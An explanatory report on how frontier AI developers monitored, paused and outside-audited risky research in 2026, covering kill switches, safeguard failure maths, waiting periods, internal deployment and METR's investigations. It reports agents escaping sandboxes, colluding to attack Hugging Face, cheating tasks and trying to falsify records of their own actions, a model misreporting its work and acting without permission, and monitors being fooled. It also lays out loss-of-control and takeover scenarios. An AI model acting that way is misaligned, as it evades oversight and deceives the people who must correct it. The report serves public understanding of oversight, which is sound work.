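CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes Control Room, a central system OpenAI built to stop runs that are already under way. Every research job has to register with it, and any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. Before the model produces output, the software running it checks that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws that permission, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds.

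Stopping the model requires no action from the job's program, which may keep running without it. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models produce no output until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitor orders a stop. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These steps could take up to an hour, and in September staff took about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often it has used the system.

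### When safeguards fail together

David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he resigned. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI already relies on several layers, but they help less if they fail for the same reasons.

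If three safeguards, such as containment, monitoring and a way to stop the run, each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, then all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause arises with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each safeguard also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.09. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or one in 93, and the common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

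| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that three safeguards all fail | Chance that four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 510 | about 1 in 910 |
| 10% | about 1 in 93 | about 1 in 99 |
| 20% | about 1 in 49 | about 1 in 50 |

If a tenth of failures have common causes, adding a fourth safeguard makes almost no difference. The developer would gain far more by finding and removing those causes.

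Nuclear engineers learned from experience that backup systems can fail together when they are exposed to the same hazard. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled all but one of the many emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

An AI developer's safeguards can also share a common cause of failure. In July OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure that many jobs shared, and the company has since removed some of these shared services. The monitor on each frontier run is a model, so it may share blind spots with the model it watches. A capable model is also a common cause, and unlike a tsunami, it can look for the weak point in each safeguard. The managers who approve a run are layers of protection too, but they may all read the same documents and want to meet the same release date.

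The risk also depends on how many times a model tries to get past the safeguards. Even if the safeguards together fail only once in 1,000 attempts, a model that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Asianet Newsable reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would take about 67,000 runs. Ordinary training may prompt escape attempts less often than a test does, but the model works on tasks a great many times during training.

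Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of failures that AI safeguards have in common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to estimate the remaining risk based on how well their safeguards work together. Until they can do this well, a reviewer should be suspicious of any safety case that multiplies separate failure rates without explaining why the failures are independent.

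### What companies have stopped

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August, and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

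OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and the early evidence of Astra's cyber ability. According to Axios, it told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Staff used the pause to start introducing the stricter isolation and wider monitoring. Before starting the largest run, they used smaller ones to look for misbehaviour and check the safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that safety and alignment work moved to the secured environments first. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure for either.

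The September incident occurred about three weeks after the largest run began. The expanded monitoring worked, but the earlier changes had missed a configuration error that left a way to reach the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, rather than stopping only the run that had gone wrong. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

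In September, OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though there had been no known incident involving the model. Head of safety systems Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

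OpenAI gave up relatively little by making this decision. It hopes to put the same base model through more RL, so it keeps the results of pre-training, and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. A model that misleads customers about its work is also a poor product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weak evidence that the company would give up a model customers badly wanted.

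Anthropic may have done that with Mythos, which it held back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that holding it back had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier RL environments after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By the time of these suspensions, it had already found the open internet connection that made the break-ins possible.

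### One delay or two?

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training by more than a month while it improved the protection of its weights. Amodei announced the same delay on 30 November, saying that pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks later than planned. He cited alignment as well as security, and said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

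Tech Trenches treats these as the same delay, and it is probably right. Both concern a new frontier base model, last more than a month, and are partly about protecting weights. A decision made shortly before 26 October would also fit a run due to begin in November. But Anthropic does not seem to have said that they are the same, and Hindustan Times described the delay in the prospectus as having already happened. Without further evidence, it is safer to count one delay than to credit Anthropic with two.

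Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and that it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it is hard to judge how much this improved security without knowing how serious the issues were.

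The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic had warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, yet its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay. The delay also did not stop Anthropic from selling its existing models, and it had released two new ones on 9 November.

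Tech Trenches' main complaint is that outsiders cannot verify any of this, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see pre-training begin. The prospectus makes it likely that Anthropic did postpone something, since a company can face legal penalties for making false statements to investors. It does not show that the postponement made the next model any safer.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

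Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause for as long as it needed to put safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, before its models' first known break-in. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and build the same dangerous model with fewer safeguards. But the condition leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, because the company judges its own safeguards and its own lead. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could often claim that its lead is too small.

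Anthropic has nevertheless delayed a major training run since then, and Amodei still says of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The company can still stop, but the February change made doing so much more a matter of choice.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training or testing already under way only after their models had broken into someone else's systems or got round a restriction. Without an incident to prompt them, they postponed a run that had not begun or held back a release. This is roughly what Collingridge would have predicted, since it costs less to postpone a run than to interrupt one. But much of the known harm happened during training and testing, where companies have so far acted late. This record fits Robinson's criticism of OpenAI that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures".

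None of the known pauses in training was long. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's delay is six weeks unless the company extends it. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead, which is a large loss but leaves it in front. An unconditional promise matters most when the necessary work would take longer than the lead, and there is no known case of this.

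Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. A safety case could partly answer this objection. If Anthropic published the claims it expects to support before pre-training begins, and the evidence it would accept for each, outsiders could judge in January whether it had met its own standard.

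## Models put to work inside the company

Anthropic's delay concerns a model that has not been trained yet. Once a company has trained a model, it has to decide what its staff may do with it, above all whether they may use it to build the next one. It can make this decision without telling anyone. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

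### What changes when only staff use a model

A company has less reason to restrain a model that only its staff use, because the model's bad behaviour won't drive away customers. Safeguards also often make a model less useful, so Stix and colleagues expect pressure to weaken them for internal use. Staff may also retrain a copy for their own project, and other employees can then build on that copy without knowing how it was retrained.

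An internal model may also have permissions that no company would give to a customer's copy. It may be able to read the code that trains and monitors models, change that code, and put the changes into effect. An engineer normally approves each change, but models can write code faster than people can read it. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of which permissions companies grant. On the volume of code, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

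Faults in internal models are also harder to notice. Stix and colleagues cite reports that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 at one point had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, so anyone could question it and compare the answers. If someone gave an internal model a similar instruction, only people inside the company could notice, and perhaps only those allowed to see the model's instructions.

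This makes it hard to decide how many employees should have access. Giving the whole company access to a model, including contractors, creates more opportunities for a thief or a disgruntled employee, while limiting it to the chief executive and a few researchers leaves fewer people to notice misuse. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on what each person needs, with a team to run internal deployment and a separate board to oversee it. They also recommend testing a model for deceptive behaviour before staff begin to use it. Since November, OpenAI has required a safety review before internal deployment, which is a step towards these recommendations.

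### Losing control through automated research

Stix and colleagues describe how a company could lose control of a model that does its research. Staff give the model a broad task, such as improving AI research. It does well, so they give it more computing power and less supervision. It then runs into obstacles, perhaps a slow ethics review or someone trying to change its objective. Getting round these obstacles produces better results, so training rewards the behaviour and the model does it more often. Eventually the model hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring or influences how its successors are trained. By the time anyone finds out, staff can no longer remove it.

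The early steps are realistic. Companies already use models for much of their research engineering, and they have a commercial reason to trust a model that performs well. OpenAI even resumed internal use of a model that had published private test results, although with better monitoring.

Models have also bypassed obstacles to finish a task, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear that reward explains this, because OpenAI says its scoring already penalised the behaviour behind the September incident. So fixing the reward may not be enough to prevent the scenario.

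There is much less evidence for scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The examples they cite come from controlled experiments, in which the models schemed incompetently. In the break-ins it investigated, Anthropic found no sign of a model with its own goals. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a model that schemed well would leave few signs.

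For the scenario to end in catastrophe, a model would have to keep working against people who knew about it and were trying to shut it down. No recorded incident resembles this last step. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which suggests that a model could reach the systems it would need. But staff were able to stop the runs, as they did again in September.

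A company could also lose control without any scheming, if its models improved too quickly for people to check them. In a calculation by Stix and colleagues, training methods normally improve threefold a year, so the same result needs a third of the computing power a year later. A model that raised this to ninefold would let the company make a year's progress in six months. That would double the rate of progress, because the gains multiply. Stix and colleagues call it a tripling, but a tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement a year (3 × 3 × 3).

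Even a doubling in speed would halve the time testers have with each model before a better one replaces it. This assumes the speed-up lasts, which depends on how strong the feedback is.

### A company that pulls ahead unseen

The other scenario, in which automated research secretly puts one company far ahead, could happen even if no model misbehaves. Most of the gains come from better software, so outsiders see no new data centres. The company's AI workforce then outcompetes ordinary firms in one industry after another, faster than regulators can respond. Governments come to depend on it, or a few people with unrestricted access to the model use it to seize power. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse, but Stix and colleagues fear that a model could do most of their work.

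A company could plausibly keep its internal progress secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that Anthropic's rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. Holding back a release for safety reasons can hide more of this progress. Scripps News reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, so its staff may have more capable models than the public for longer.

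It is harder to see how one company would get far ahead. Suppose a company leads its rival by three months, and a new model doubles its rate of progress. If the rival builds a similar model three months later, its rate doubles too. The lead is still three months, although each month now represents twice as much progress. The lead in months grows only if the rival cannot copy the method or lacks the chips to use it.

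Keeping the best models secret for years would also be expensive, because companies pay for chips partly with revenue from customers. A company would need very patient investors or a large income from older models. Anthropic has continued to update its Mythos and Fable models while holding back newer ones.

The final step, from commercial dominance to political power, is the most speculative. A government still controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply, and it could act against a company if it knew what was happening. Reporting on internal models would therefore help guard against this scenario, even if people disagree about how likely it is.

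### When feedback leads to acceleration

Both scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. A model helps researchers find better training methods, those methods produce a better model sooner, and the better model helps even more. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a feedback loop does not by itself imply runaway growth. Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

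Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, and each new model makes research 25 per cent faster. If each generation also needs 10 per cent more work than the one before, each generation's development time is 1.1 / 1.25, or 0.88, times the previous one's. The next three generations take about 10.6, 9.3 and 8.2 months. If each generation instead needs 40 per cent more work, the multiplier is 1.12, and they take about 13.4, 15.1 and 16.9 months. With the same help from models, progress can speed up or slow down depending on how much more work each generation needs.

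The accelerating case cannot last. If it did, the company would finish infinitely many generations within 100 months. At some point, chips, data or the time an experiment takes would limit the pace.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out the condition more exactly. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster through AI alone, even if the company adds no staff or training chips. Their basic model has three links, each measured by how many per cent one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent:

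- *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements. In older industries the equivalent figure is well below 1.
- *b* is the effect of better algorithms on a model's capability.
- *c* is the effect of a more capable model on the rate of further improvements.

Acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

The threshold is 1 because a 1 per cent gain requires a larger absolute improvement as the algorithms get better, so growth stays steady only if the improvements increase as fast as the algorithms themselves. With invented values of 0.3 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 1 for *c*, the total is 0.8 and growth gradually fades. If *c* rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

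Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Even if a model writes the code for an experiment in seconds, the experiment still takes time to run on the chips, so computing power could be a bottleneck. Human judgement could be another, if models turn out to be poor at choosing which experiments to run.

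They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. If AI can improve a process that accounts for only half of a training run's cost, making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut the total by 50%. The acceleration might therefore look dramatic for a while and then stop.

More revenue can loosen these limits, since a company whose models sell well can buy more chips. Companies also learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. It also finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, so waiting to see acceleration may mean acting late.

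### How much models speed up research now

The available measures cover different things. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when Claude carries it out under human supervision, and it used its own models to rate the work.

The index measures a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be about 35 per cent faster (1 / 0.74 = 1.35). The real gain could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with projects that people lead.

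In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such a system can save a lot of labour, but it is far from able to run a research programme.

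In its own assessment, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR later reviewed the question and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic's finding could still be correct.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied.

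This is good evidence that models still struggle with long projects, but it does not rule out a large speed-up, because a company could save a lot of time by giving models thousands of short tasks. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies.

Even a doubled pace would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. Some of it may come from additional chips and staff, and one model can speed up research without the next model speeding it up further. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the acceleration is self-sustaining using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the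 actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

By that estimate, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026. But the estimate is rough and based partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. They want companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and running models for research, along with the share of technical advances that comes from AI. Companies could report these figures without revealing how they train their models, and outsiders could then see whether the gap was closing.

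### The waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which models help build their successors, without stopping it. Amodei described it as an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

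Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to every use of AI in AI research, where it has done mundane tasks such as filtering data for years.

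Waiting to use a new model internally delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers continue to work with the previous model. If the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would have taken 14 / 1.25 = 11.2 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays progress by 2.8 days. A 60-day wait delays it by 12 days, and a 90-day wait by 18.

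| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A wait therefore has little effect while models contribute modestly to research, and more as their contribution grows. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A 60-day rule would stop any model from improving its successors until 60 days after its own training ended, however fast research became. If the company were finishing a new model every 30 days, its researchers would always be working with one at least two generations behind the newest.

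Critics mostly object that the delay is too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. He calculates that six waits of 14 days would delay that model by at most 84 days, assuming research stops during each wait. If research continues with the older model and each new one is 25 per cent faster, the total delay is only about 17 days.

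Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. In the forecast, a 14-day wait for each new AI model delays superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. These figures are only illustrations because they depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI will improve. Still, both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

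### Time to study the model

The better argument for a waiting period is that it gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. A hidden flaw is easier to deal with while it affects one model than after that model has written its successor's training code. Fourteen days may be too short for this. OpenAI needed three and a half weeks to decide that Astra had reached its Critical level of cyber ability, and it already knew what it was looking for. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been long enough for that work, but might still be too short to find faults like those behind Anthropic's first break-in, which happened in April and became known in July.

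Anthropic's rule allows staff to use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work during the wait. This gives safety researchers a small head start. If the model makes their work 25 per cent faster, they do 17.5 days' worth of work in 14 days, while their colleagues in capabilities research do 14 days' worth.

However, the exemption could give a model that has been studied only briefly access to the monitoring and security systems meant to restrain it, where a scheming model could do the most damage. Until the first tests are finished, staff could let the model suggest changes to those systems but not make them. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Such a delay offers more protection than restricting one kind of research.

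### How a company could get round the wait

The rule depends on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, which is often hard. RLHF would have qualified as safety work, but it also made language models much more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as which. A company could follow the rule's wording and still avoid the delay by describing most work on training methods as alignment.

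The 14 days begin after training, but a checkpoint can do useful work while training continues. Unless the rule covers checkpoints, a company could use an almost finished model for research and declare the training complete later. Under the proposed law, it could also introduce improvements in small steps, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable than the last.

Even a company that follows the rule honestly can reduce its effect. During the wait, it could run experiments that need little help from AI and save the rest for afterwards. If it would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway, the rule changes nothing.

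Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A rule could start the waiting period on the day a checkpoint first outperforms the company's best existing model, and forbid using the checkpoint in capabilities research from that day. It could also require someone outside the research team to approve each exemption for safety work. The company's computers already have to record which model runs which job, so an evaluator with access to those records could check for forbidden uses. Without that access, outsiders must rely on Anthropic's own statement that it waited.

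## What outsiders are allowed to see before release

A government cannot ask about a model it does not know exists. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Outsiders know them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. A regulator who asked about Anthropic's products that autumn could have received full and honest answers without learning of these models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that such internal systems could remain invisible to regulators.

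Outsiders first need to be told that a model is being developed. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the data, methods and computing power involved. A report due when training starts would reach officials months before release, while they still had time to ask questions.

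Outsiders now learn about unreleased models in five main ways, and the company controls the first four.

| Channel | Who grants access | What outsiders learn | Who may publish | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The company | What the company decides to include | The company | Mainly the company |
| Government testing | The company, by agreement | How a model performs in the institute's tests | The institute, within the agreement | The company, or a government with legal powers |
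| Embedded evaluator | The company | Internal models, data and staff opinions | The evaluator, usually after redactions | The company |
| Investigation after an incident | The company | Records that fall within an agreed scope | The investigators, usually after redactions | The company |
| Whistleblower | Nobody, because the employee already has it | Whatever the job reveals | The employee or a journalist, at some legal risk | The board, a regulator or a court |

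### Company reports and government tests

Outside reviewers can improve a voluntary report even when they cannot compel the company to write one. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, which METR also reviewed.

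A reviewer who reads a report both with and without redactions can also tell the public whether the missing passages would change its conclusion, without revealing what they contain. Anthropic shared both versions of its draft with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Government institutes can run their own tests. Kolt and colleagues note that some developers promised the UK government "early or priority access" to their models. But Britain's AI Security Institute depends on that cooperation and cannot block a release. Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives safety information needs to be able to keep it secret, understand it, act on it and stay independent. The institute has the expertise, but if its testers found something alarming, ministers would still have to persuade the company to respond.

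### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, and so may hear about a model while it is still in training. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an early example, in which one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the monitors, software that watches for severe misbehaviour by AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because the monitors can read their reasoning.

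Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine unpublished evidence about whether staff could control those models. The companies decided which unpublished evidence METR could make public but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

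METR published this warning in May, less than two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It was broadly right, but no outsider could require OpenAI to act on it.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, two months before OpenAI's outside assessors arrived. Evaluators who work alongside staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Rotating the evaluators, or having a second organisation check their work, would reduce this risk.

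### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of the pace of research at Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at a frontier developer so far. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

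METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 alongside its Claude Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included models that the public had not seen.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because people had answered without much thought and a company speeds up less than its employees do.

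The figure of 1.9 also has weaknesses. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

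The redactions affect one of the most important findings for policy. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the review. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, so other researchers cannot check it for mistakes.

METR's estimate appears to conflict with what Anthropic told the public in August, that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". Some of the conflict disappears because METR's 1.9 includes every cause of the acceleration, not only AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation at the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so the speed-up from AI could have been below or above a factor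 of 2. METR's estimate also included models that Anthropic finished after its August statement.

But Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that exceeding two overall was "plausible". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the company thought it was to a threshold in its own policy.

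METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could act on that judgement. Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period 25 days after METR published the review. The review may have contributed to the decision, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

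### Six days at OpenAI

After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR urged companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

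The visit was meant to last two days. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of what each agent did and reasoned, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

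They then checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Other investigators could use the same method, but it only works if the company hands over a complete set of messages.

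The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks they could not complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. At least a fifth showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the automated scoring, not people.

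Most of this supports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the attack, and they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them, the misbehaviour during earlier training, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They did not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters more for catastrophic risk than the exact sequence of the attack.

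OpenAI could redact unpublished information. It limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some detail about how the main model had been trained and used. METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it noted.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5 per cent of the attackers had been running the same model. The analysing agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of deliberate deception but was not confident it would have noticed one. A different developer's model would have been a better choice for at least part of the work.

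### What employees can reveal

Employees learn about problems through their work, without the company having to disclose them. An engineer who sees a worrying test result or an unreported incident can tell a manager or the board and, if that fails, a regulator or a journalist. The regulator or journalist then has to decide whether to believe the engineer, and usually asks the company for a response. A tip may prove little by itself, but an official can learn from it that a model exists and which records to ask for.

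In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of discussions about its technology. Executives told the whole company in April, but not the public or the FBI. Outsiders learned of the theft about 15 months later, in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, relying on two people who knew about it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Employees' protection depends on the law where they work.

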